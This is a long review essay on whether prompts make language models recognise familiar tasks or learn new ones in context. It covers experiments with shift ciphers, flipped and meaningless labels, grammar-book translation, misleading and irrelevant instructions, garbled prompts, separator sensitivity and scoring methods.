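If a prompt works by calling up something learned in training, it should work better when that thing appeared often in the training text. Two papers from 2022 turned this idea into practical advice. Arora and colleagues, in *Ask Me Anything*, had models rewrite tasks as open questions rather than choices between "true" and "false", partly because questions followed by answers are much more common in training text. With this method, an open model with 6 billion parameters matched or beat few-shot GPT-3, a far larger model, on 15 of 20 benchmarks. The method also combined the answers to several prompts, so the question format explains only part of the result. Gonen and colleagues, in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, found that prompts generally produced better results when their wording had lower perplexity, meaning that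 the model assigned it a higher probability.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 pairs of tasks that are about equally complex but differ in how often they occur online. One task was decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. The most common shifts in web text are 1, 3 and 13, and GPT-4 scored below 3 percent on all the others. It formed 76 percent of acronyms correctly when using the first letter of each word, but only 3 percent when using the second. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32) correctly 33 percent of the time, but never got the right result when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

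The cipher prompts always named the shift and included an example, so the task was clear. In one case the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This sentence is fluent and has the right number of words. GPT-4 had apparently recognised what kind of answer to give but couldn't do the decoding, as one would expect if a prompt can only call up abilities the model already has.

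McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models, and they used plain prompts that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. They later extended the work to five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024) and again found that performance depended on how common a task is.

Reasoning models have since closed much of the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on five of these pairs. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions, scoring 100 percent on one kind of acronym and 99.9 percent on the other. The similar scores could just mean that the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order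 than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers and acronyms, it also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version, even where its accuracy was the same. The other three pairs did not show this difference in tokens.

Counting how often a task occurs online can't prove that frequency causes the difference. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a controlled test in which researchers inserted a task into the training data at chosen frequencies and trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. Whether a task is too rare to learn therefore depends on the model's size, which may be another reason newer models have fewer gaps of the kind GPT-4 had.

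Two other papers from 2026 are harder to interpret. *Strategy-Induct* reports that prompts that spelled out a strategy improved decoding most on uncommon shifts, possibly because they explained what to do when a letter runs past the end of the alphabet. Such a prompt tells the model how to do the task, which Reynolds and McDonell thought a prompt didn't need to do. A defender of their view could reply that the strategy breaks a rare task into familiar steps.

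The other is a programming test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026). The best of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, the best score was about 11 percent, although the prompts contained full documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. It seems likely that the design of these languages, and not just their unfamiliarity, explains a good part of the gap. Their inventors made them hard to use on purpose, and a good Python programmer would struggle with them too. Scores also don't follow how common the languages are. Models did better in Befunge-98, with 86 public repositories on GitHub, than in Brainfuck, with 2,028, though repository counts are a rough measure of training data.

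### Roles and simulated authors

Assigning a role is the usual form of the memetic proxy. Reynolds and McDonell explain its effect by noting that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue a text, so the model resembles a superposition of many authors. A role leaves fewer plausible authors. If the text mentions a masterful translator, a clumsy translation is less likely to follow.

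In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus developed this idea in the essay *Simulators*. On this account, the model is a simulator, and the characters whose words it produces are simulacra. A simulated fool may give a foolish answer even if the model has the information for a better one. This is close to Cammarata's reply to Lacker that GPT-3 was completing what the AI in the text would say. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took up a similar idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They imagine a model that claims to have thought of an object in a game of twenty questions. If the user regenerates the last reply several times, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers, because it never settled on one.

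A simulated expert is only as good as what the weights contain about the subject, and the model may also pick the wrong expert. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a prompt about a machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person most qualified to answer a question. In their example, the question was how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, and the expert was Elon Musk. He is a plausible character for such a story, but he may not be the most qualified person.

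Expert roles now seem to do very little for factual questions. *Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 report from the Wharton School, tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in fields such as science, engineering and law. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field made no significant difference, except with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it that it was a layperson or a small child often made its answers worse.

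The task-recognition view can explain this asymmetry. Developers have trained these models to answer exam questions as well as the models can, so the role of a physicist neither clarifies the task nor adds any knowledge of physics. The role of a toddler, however, calls for a different kind of answer. A role may still be useful when the user cares about tone, audience or point of view, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

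### Recognition and understanding

A model may understand a task even if the prompt only calls up something it has already learned, though people who say that a prompt "merely" does this tend to assume otherwise. A translator who receives a French letter with the note "English, please" already knows French. She works out what the sender wants and uses that ability, and we would normally say that she understood the request. A model that does the same may understand the task in that sense. But a customer can also select a drink from a vending machine with a coin, and nobody thinks the machine understands what the customer wants. To decide which comparison is better, we would need to know how flexibly a model gets from the request to the task, and we can't learn that from a good answer to one prompt.

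The view also has difficulty with tasks that are absent from training. In the formula, such a task has zero prior probability and so never gains any weight. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) is consistent with this, reporting that popular models did worse than simple baselines on newly invented language tasks. But the Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that GPT-3 was almost perfect on a task it is unlikely to have seen before, an artificial one that paired sports with animals and vegetables with sports.

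Models may handle new tasks by combining things they have learned. The Stanford AI Lab suggests that a model could perform new tasks by applying general operations, such as copying and swapping, to new material. Tong and colleagues show that a model can carry out an unfamiliar task by following a plan made of familiar steps, with an error no greater than the accumulated errors of the steps, but someone has to supply the plan.

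This answer makes the view harder to test. Xie and colleagues knew exactly which concepts their small models had learned because they had written the list, but nobody has such a list for a large commercial model. If "decode a shift of three" is a learned task, then success with a shift of two counts against the view. But if the learned task is "follow whatever rule the examples share", almost any success can count as recognition.

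## The view that a model can learn the task from the prompt

Proponents of the task-learning view accept that many prompts only identify a familiar task, but they think a model can also learn a new rule from a prompt. Testing this directly would mean choosing a rule that was absent from the training data and seeing whether the model applies it to new cases, but nobody can confirm that a rule is new by inspecting the model's weights. Early experiments therefore used familiar tasks and changed the labels in the demonstrations to contradict what the model had learned in training.

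### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether demonstrations need correct labels. They gave models 16 demonstrations at a time, using 26 datasets that covered tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering, and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. It should have collapsed if the models were learning from the pairs of inputs and labels. The result held for nearly all of the 12 setups (six models, each used in two ways), though they tested the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six datasets.

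Other changes lowered performance more. In most setups, taking the demonstration texts from an unrelated source cut scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels cut them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. So the demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what the texts looked like, which labels were allowed and how to lay out an answer. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means capturing how the inputs relate to the labels, but that they did learn in a broader sense that includes adapting to the format and the range of labels.

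This test is weak because random labels contain no rule to learn. When there are two labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so a model that looked for a pattern would find none and could rely on its earlier training. The experiment shows that models can do these tasks without correct pairs, but not that they are unable to learn from pairs. Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, which does create a rule. One model lost nearly 10 points in classification, but in the other three cases the models kept 92 to 100 percent of the benefit of demonstrations. Both models in this test were small, with 774 million and 6 billion parameters.

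### Flipped labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, repeated the test with much larger models. In one experiment they swapped the two labels throughout the demonstrations, as in this example with invented film reviews:

| Review | Usual label | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film" | positive | negative |
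| "Dull from start to finish" | negative | positive |
| "The cast is superb" | positive | negative |
| "I wanted my money back" | negative | positive |
| "A delight for the whole family" | positive | (the model answers) |

A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of the labels will call the last review positive, while one that follows the demonstrations will call it negative. The researchers scored answers by the usual labels, so they marked "negative" as wrong. A low score therefore means that the model followed the new rule, and a score of 50 percent means that it did no better than guessing under either rule.

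With ordinary demonstrations, 16 for each label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 percent on average across the tasks. If it had ignored the flipped labels it would have stayed there, and if it had followed them perfectly it would have dropped to 9.7 percent. It scored 22.5 percent. For a rough estimate of how often it followed the new rule, let f be the share of cases in which it did so, and assume that it was otherwise as accurate as before:

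90.3 × (1 − f) + 9.7 × f = 22.5

This gives f ≈ 0.84, so the model followed the flipped labels about five times out of six. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to chance, consistent with Min and colleagues' findings.

Instruction tuning can make models less likely to follow flipped labels. PaLM, a Google model, scored as low as 31 percent when all the labels were flipped, but its instruction-tuned versions never scored below chance. They may have treated the labels as mistakes, which is often sensible. But OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so this training doesn't always have that effect. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made two other families of models, LLaMA and Falcon, significantly less accurate too.

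These results show that large models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but not that they learned much from it. With two labels, the model only has to learn from the demonstrations that the labels have been swapped. It still relies on its training to tell a good review from a bad one. A supporter of the task-recognition view could even count "sentiment with the labels swapped" as a familiar task.

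### Meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues also replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar". These labels give no hint of the task, so the model has to work out from the examples which difference between the texts matters. The change hurt small models a lot and most large ones very little. On one task, deciding whether a sentence follows from another, two smaller versions of OpenAI's Codex scored close to chance, while the largest scored above 80 percent. When the researchers also scrambled all the words in the inputs, even the largest models failed on almost every task. This suggests that the large models had been using the meaning of the texts to find the rule.

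Their most direct test of a new rule used lists of 16 random whole numbers instead of language. A hidden formula with random coefficients divided the lists into two groups. The model saw examples from each group and had to place a new list in the right one. Since the researchers generated each formula for the test, the model could not have memorized it in training. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. This is fairly good evidence of task learning, although neither Codex nor PaLM could beat a standard statistical classifier on the same kind of problem.

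Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to measure recognition and learning separately. They define task recognition as what a model can do without knowing which label belongs to which input:

P(y | x, pairs) = P(y | x, inputs, labels)

Here x is the new input and y is the answer. "Pairs" means the demonstrations as given, and "inputs" and "labels" mean the same material without the pairing between them. Task learning is what the model gains from the pairing.

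The researchers tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models of various sizes on 16 classification datasets under three conditions. The "gold" condition had correct labels and ordinary wording, so a model could both recognize the task and learn it from the prompt. The "random" condition kept the wording but drew the labels at random, so a model could only recognize the task. The "abstract" condition removed all wording that described the task and used numbers, letters or symbols as labels. The researchers also changed which number stood for which class between prompts, because they had found that models associate "0" with "negative".

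With random labels, even the smallest models performed well above guessing, but performance stayed roughly flat with larger models and more demonstrations. GPT-3's smallest version scored about 10 points above guessing with eight demonstrations. Performance with abstract labels started lower and rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ordinary ones. The gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

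This largely explains why the earlier results seemed to conflict. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and they generally used 16 demonstrations. At that scale, models rely mostly on recognizing the task, and wrong labels do little harm. The explanation is incomplete because the two later papers report different results for the largest GPT-3 model. Pan and colleagues found that it learned abstract labels well, whereas Wei and colleagues found that it often did much worse with "foo" and "bar" as labels and classed it with the small models. They used different datasets and prompts, but neither paper shows which difference was responsible.

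The two abilities also seem to interfere with each other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed models through training and found that in-context learning was worse when recognition and learning competed more strongly. Other researchers have linked the two abilities to different attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

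Pan and colleagues define recognition more narrowly than Reynolds and McDonell or Xie and colleagues understood it. Under the broader idea, a model that uses the pairs as evidence about which familiar task the user wants is still recognizing the task. Pan and colleagues would count this as learning because it depends on the pairs. They acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which models match patterns in the prompt to concepts from training.

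### Learning a language from a book

A harder test uses a language that barely appears in a model's training data. In linguistics olympiads, school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 629 such problems. One puzzle, about the Malian language Bangime, includes translations of "We hit the bird" and "We hear you" and asks for "We hear the bird". The solver has to identify the words and notice that the verb comes last. To remove puzzles that the models might be able to solve from training alone, the researchers asked the questions without the example sentences, checked the answers and discarded 29 of 93 puzzles.

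Results on the remaining 64 puzzles depended heavily on the language. All the models solved a puzzle about Engenni, in which words did not change form. On Bangime, most solved everything except the one problem that required adding an affix. None solved more than one question about Ayutla Mixe, which packs a lot of grammar into single words. Marking the boundaries between the parts of words helped the better models, so some of the difficulty probably came from how they split text into tokens. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old. Still, the simple puzzles show that they could work out a few rules of an unfamiliar language from examples, though they did better when those rules resembled English ones.

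Tanzer and colleagues (2023) proposed a larger version of this test in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*. They tested models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesia and almost no presence on the web. The models received material from a linguist's grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences. The researchers scored the translations from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a reference. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for a person who had studied the same materials. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content.

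A model that translates better with a grammar book in its prompt may not have learned the book's rules. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement came from the sentences. They got comparable results by training an ordinary translation model, which suggests that the task doesn't require anything like studying a grammar. Information about grammar was more useful for other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

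This finding counts against the claim that models can learn a language by reading an explanation of how it works. It doesn't refute the weaker view that a model can learn a task from the prompt. The translated sentences are demonstrations, and a model that has seen almost no Kalamang must get most of the vocabulary from the prompt, which it doesn't need to do for French.

### Learning rules from a long document

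Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this stronger claim with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or collections of material. Experts invented some of the material (for example, the legal system of a fictional country), altered some, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The prompt contained everything needed for each task. Without the material, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks, so the knowledge it needed was evidently not in its weights.

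With the material, the ten models solved 17.2 percent of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7 percent, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.1 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2 percent. All ten models date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones, so these scores describe the state of the art at the end of that year. Newer models do not necessarily do better, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1 percent, well below GPT-5.1.

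The scoring was very strict. Each task came with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and an answer had to meet all of them. Suppose that a model met each requirement with a probability of 92 percent, independently of the others. It would meet all of them with a probability of

0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25

which is slightly better than GPT-5.1's score. Real requirements aren't independent, so this says nothing precise about how many GPT-5.1 met. But it does show that a model could learn most of what a document contains and still fail three quarters of the tasks.

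In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery from a software manual, and the user asked it to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused because the command wasn't in the manual. But its alternative plan left out the compulsory airspace request, the drone's number and its destination, so it had applied only some of the manual's rules.

Dou and colleagues found that the models ignored relevant material in more than half of their failures and misused it in at least 60 percent. One answer can contain several kinds of error. About a third or more of the failures also included formatting mistakes, which have little to do with learning. The models succeeded an average of 11.8 percent of the time on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulation, which were harder than tasks that supplied the rules. The researchers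 did not test people, so we don't know how far behind them these models were.

CL-bench therefore supports the view that models can use new information from a prompt, though unreliably. It doesn't show that they acquire new abilities. Dou and colleagues say that models use their existing reasoning ability to work with the new knowledge in these tasks.

### Building a new task from familiar ones

Tong and colleagues propose that a model might also manage a new task by following a plan made of familiar steps. For instance, it may already be able to extract a field from a record, convert it to another format, check the result and combine it with others. A prompt that sets out these steps can help it complete a new task that requires them. The result of each step becomes part of the input to the next.

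Errors accumulate, so a plan with ten steps that each fail 1 percent of the time can go wrong up to 10 percent of the time. A single bad step can ruin the result even if the others are good. For example, a cipher with a shift of two can be decoded by decoding a shift of one twice. GPT-4 nearly always failed at a shift of two and usually succeeded at a shift of one, but its good results were on text that decoded to English. The first of the two decodings would instead turn one meaningless string into another, a step that might well be as unfamiliar as the original task.

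On this account, recognition and learning seem less distinct. The model recognises every step but gets the rule that connects them from the prompt, which counts as task learning. Similarly, a person learning a new recipe usually already knows how to chop, fry and boil.

### Whether this deserves to be called learning

In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argues that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning, but that experiments are needed to determine how well it works. After a large set of tests that accounted for memorisation, changes in the data and the wording of prompts, he concluded that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited. The choice of model, examples and prompt style mattered less as the number of examples grew. The models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them vulnerable when new cases differed from the examples.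 They also did well on some tasks and badly on others that were formally similar. His results suggest that a model can learn from a prompt without reliably extracting the general rule behind its examples.

Another objection is that a model has learned nothing if it has to start again in the next conversation. The usual reply is that learning is different from retention. We would still say that someone learned the rules of a card game if she played it well one evening and forgot them by the following week. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues also use "learning" this way when they distinguish learning during training from learning "at inference time", when somebody queries the model.

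The objection is harder to answer if we compare the prompt to a dictionary. A tourist who looks up every word has not learned the language, even while he is holding the dictionary. This comparison fits many CL-bench tasks, where the rules are written out and the model has to find and apply them. It doesn't fit the experiments with "foo" and "bar" or the hidden formula, because the rule isn't written in the prompt. The model has to infer it from the examples before applying it to a new case, which is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by learning a rule.

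## Whether models respond to what an instruction means

Most of the experiments on task learning changed the demonstrations, but researchers can also change the instruction. If a model works by understanding its instruction, a wrong instruction should make its answers worse, and a reworded one should make no difference.

### Wrong instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested the first prediction on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories. In these examples, P stands for the premise and H for the hypothesis:

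| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | P Are we justified in saying that "H"? |
| Moderately misleading | P Can that be paraphrased as: "H"? |
| Extremely misleading | P Is this a sports news? H |
| Irrelevant | P If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong. "H"? |
| Null | P H |

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and usually had between 4 and 256 solved examples to learn from. In these few-shot tests, irrelevant templates worked as well as instructive ones for every model. GPT-3, with 16 examples, did about equally well in every category except null, where it scored below 50 percent. Misleading templates hurt some of the other models, but some did worse with the moderately misleading templates and others with the extremely misleading ones.

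The choice of answer words mattered much more. When the researchers made "no" rather than "yes" the right answer for entailment, ALBERT's median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower. Another model learned faster from the question "Does the paragraph start with 'the'?", answered "yes" or "no", than from a proper instruction answered "cat" or "dog". Webson and Pavlick expected people to do the opposite.

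These few-shot results are weaker evidence than they seem. All the models except GPT-3 learned from the examples through weight updates, not in context. The examples also revealed the task. A person who has seen 16 examples where the answer to "Is this a sports news?" is "yes" whenever one sentence follows from the other may reasonably conclude that the question doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

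Without examples, most of the models, including GPT-3, barely did better than guessing, so changing the wording could make little difference. The exceptions were the T0 models, which were instruction-tuned on many tasks but not on entailment. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category of template. Even so, it scored 78 percent with the template "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model answering that question would have output "yes" every time and scored 52.7 percent.

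Webson and Pavlick rejected the possibility that the models were ignoring the templates, because models generally learned faster with instructive and irrelevant templates than with misleading and null ones. They concluded that there was little evidence that models understand instructions the way people do, but they hadn't tested their assumptions about how people would respond to the templates.

### What people do with the same prompts

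Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, gave slightly edited versions of the templates to people they recruited online. They collected 597 responses and excluded 93 participants, mostly for answering too quickly. They improved the misleading condition by choosing sentences for which the task in the prompt and the entailment task had opposite answers. One passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The prompt asks whether the passage shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the sentence doesn't follow from the passage, so a "no" shows that the respondent was judging entailment.

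People who saw an irrelevant remark still judged entailment. When the remark was a complaint about Middle English inflections, they scored 79 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4 and 83 percent for T0++. Two sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" were apparently enough to suggest the task. This undermines half of the 2021 argument, because a model that succeeds despite an irrelevant instruction is doing what people do. The researchers acknowledge that entailment may be an unusually natural default task.

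Misleading instructions did affect people and models differently. People generally did what the prompt asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment regardless. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though its results varied a lot between instructions. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but GPT-4 judged entailment on all five test items.

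A newer experiment, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), instead told models to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or double the result of a calculation. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, nearly always gave the usual correct answer, even on datasets where they were clearly good at the task. Larger models changed their answers. This resembles the results with flipped labels, where small models also kept to what they had learned in training. The 2021 finding therefore still seems to fit small models, but it fits larger ones poorly.

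Irrelevant instructions still work with recent models. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) tested instructions that avoided all vocabulary related to the task and gave no hint about how to solve it. On several combinations of model and benchmark, they matched or beat standard prompts and a program that tailors prompts to the task. It isn't surprising that the models could cope, because the prompt still included the user's question, and a mathematics problem is recognisable without the word "mathematics". It is harder to explain why unrelated text sometimes helped more than a good description did. So when rewriting a prompt improves a score, a clearer description of the task may not be the reason.

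The content of an irrelevant prompt can still matter. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) tested prompts based on theories of how people convey more than they literally say. The full prompts based on Grice's theory and relevance theory worked best. A short prompt about a fictitious theory often did better than short prompts about those two, while prompts about well-known theories unrelated to the task tended to lower accuracy. One possible reason is that the model associates a famous name with training material that interferes with the task, and has few such associations with an invented name.

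### Prompts that people cannot read

Some effective prompts are not sentences. *AutoPrompt* (2020) built prompts automatically by trying tokens and keeping those that made the right answers more likely. On the older models BERT and RoBERTa, these prompts gave higher accuracy than manually written ones on tasks such as sentiment analysis and recalling facts. However, Webson and Pavlick cite a comparison in which manual prompts did better on average than several kinds of automatic ones.

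Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for garbled prompts that have the same effect as a given ordinary prompt. They had a model, Vicuna, write 100 responses to the ordinary prompt, then repeatedly swapped tokens in a candidate prompt to make those same responses more probable. They measured how far apart the two prompts are by

distance = average of [log P(d | original) − log P(d | candidate)]

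where d is a response that the model wrote to the original prompt. The distance is zero if both prompts give every response the same probability.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4 also saw the responses and guessed that the prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which was much further away, at 19.4. So the unreadable prompt reproduced the model's behaviour better than GPT-4's readable guess did.

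However, the garbled prompt still carries meaning. It contains "aerate soil", its last string of letters includes "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess leaves out the number and adds a garden, so in this respect the garbled prompt is closer in meaning to the original than the guess is. The other published examples also keep key words, such as "stars" or "problem" and "AI". These prompts lack grammar, but the model evidently needs less of it than a human reader does.

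Many garbled prompts also work on models that weren't used to find them. Melamed and colleagues tried 100 of them on other models and had GPT-4 rate the responses. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. If the prompts exploited only a quirk of Vicuna's weights, they should hardly have worked on other models. But replacing tokens at random harmed the garbled prompts more than ordinary ones, so the strange fragments matter too. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-generated prompts activate different neurons from natural ones, which suggests that models process such text differently.

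These prompts count against the idea that a model must parse an instruction as a person would. They don't show that it ignores meaning in normal sentences, because a programmed search through a huge number of strings can find unusual ones that work even if the model does use the meaning of ordinary instructions.

### Rewording an instruction

The second prediction was that a change of wording alone should make no difference. The most striking evidence against it comes from *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 30 characters as separators between demonstrations, such as commas and hash signs, while keeping the questions and demonstrations the same. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Larger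 models were not reliably less sensitive to the separator. On a test of common sense, the gap was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion one.

GPT-4o had the largest gap on MMLU, from 78.6 percent with "@" to 33.0 percent with "?". But its average over all the separators was 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, and scores with the other separators differed much less. A question mark after each solved example may also suggest that the answer is in doubt. The models were also able to use an explanation of the separator; naming it in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

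Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found almost no sensitivity to the prompt in newer reasoning models. Ku gave eight models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, under three kinds of prompt. One simply asked for the answer, one assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one demanded only a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8.

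An ordinary significance test that finds no difference may just have too little data, so Ku also used an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, they did so in all nine comparisons. For two small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, they did so in none. That doesn't show that the small models were sensitive to the prompt, because their scores moved by 1.5 points at most. The sampling error of a score p on n questions is about

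√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,037 questions, the standard error is about 0.35 points for a score of 98.7 percent but 1.5 points for a score of 57 percent, close to the smaller model's score. At that level, chance alone can produce differences almost as large as the 2-point margin.

High scores also limit what the test can detect. GPT-5 got only about 12 questions wrong with the plain prompt, so no other prompt could have raised its score by more than 1.2 points. A bad prompt could still have lowered the score a lot, but its score was only 0.2 points lower with each of the other two prompts. Ku's paper is a single-author preprint. Its prompts changed the instructions around each question but never the question itself. GPT-5 might still be sensitive to separators or to a paraphrased question.

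### When the scoring method is to blame

Some apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. In many multiple-choice tests, software calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. A prompt that makes the model more likely to begin with "The answer is" can distort these probabilities even if the model would have gone on to give the right answer.

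*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of scoring with a method in which the model writes its answer and another language model judges whether it is correct. Across 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Strict answer-matching can cause similar variation on open questions, although a carefully written program for checking mathematical answers gave results about as stable as the judge's.

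However, a model's average score can stay stable across templates even when it gets different questions right. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time, and on the rest its success depended on the template. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, only 52 percent were consistent. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average barely moved, 14 percent of the checked questions changed between right and wrong. The researchers always took the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these changes, which mostly cancelled out in the average.

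The wording of the answer options also affects scores. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same texts in English and in Spanish. On an easier set of science questions, the English model led by 5.3 points when answers were scored by probability, but when the models wrote out their answers, the scores were 33.1 and 33.2 percent. For one-billion-parameter models, replacing the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points. Some of this gain is automatic, because choosing the most probable of several wordings for only one option favors that option. When the researchers used the most probable paraphrase of every option, the gaps between models with the same knowledge fell below 1 point.

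Better scoring doesn't remove all the sensitivity. Janeiro and colleagues cite Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark on which changes that preserve meaning made frontier models up to 12 percent less accurate. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had one model reword science questions for another to answer, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points. Both models had only 7 billion parameters. He also admits that some paraphrases added or omitted information and that the strict answer format caused some of the errors.

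### When a rewording changes the question

Rewording something without changing its meaning is hard. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, notes that "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" are nearly equivalent when the owner is talking about one animal, but someone who dislikes chihuahuas may still love dogs. So a model that responds differently to two similar wordings may be reading them correctly.

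This matters for one of the largest effects on record. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living human chooses A or B. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with one prompt and in 68.8 percent with another, a difference of 64.5 points. Wang and Zhang call the two prompts logically equivalent and offer a table to prove it. But the table fills in outcomes that the prompts leave out:

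| Your choice | Share choosing B | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | more than half | you survive | everyone survives |
| A | less than half | you survive | not stated |
| B | more than half | not stated | everyone survives |
| B | less than half | you die | you die |

The first prompt states that anyone who chooses A survives, but not that people who choose B survive if B wins. The second states that everyone survives if B wins, but it doesn't guarantee that A is safe, and it leaves out the case of an exact tie. Most readers would probably fill these gaps the same way, but they would have to infer what the other prompt states. The prompts are therefore not logically equivalent, and some of the shift may be a reasonable response to different information. The rest may be a real framing effect, but we can't tell from the experiment how large it is.

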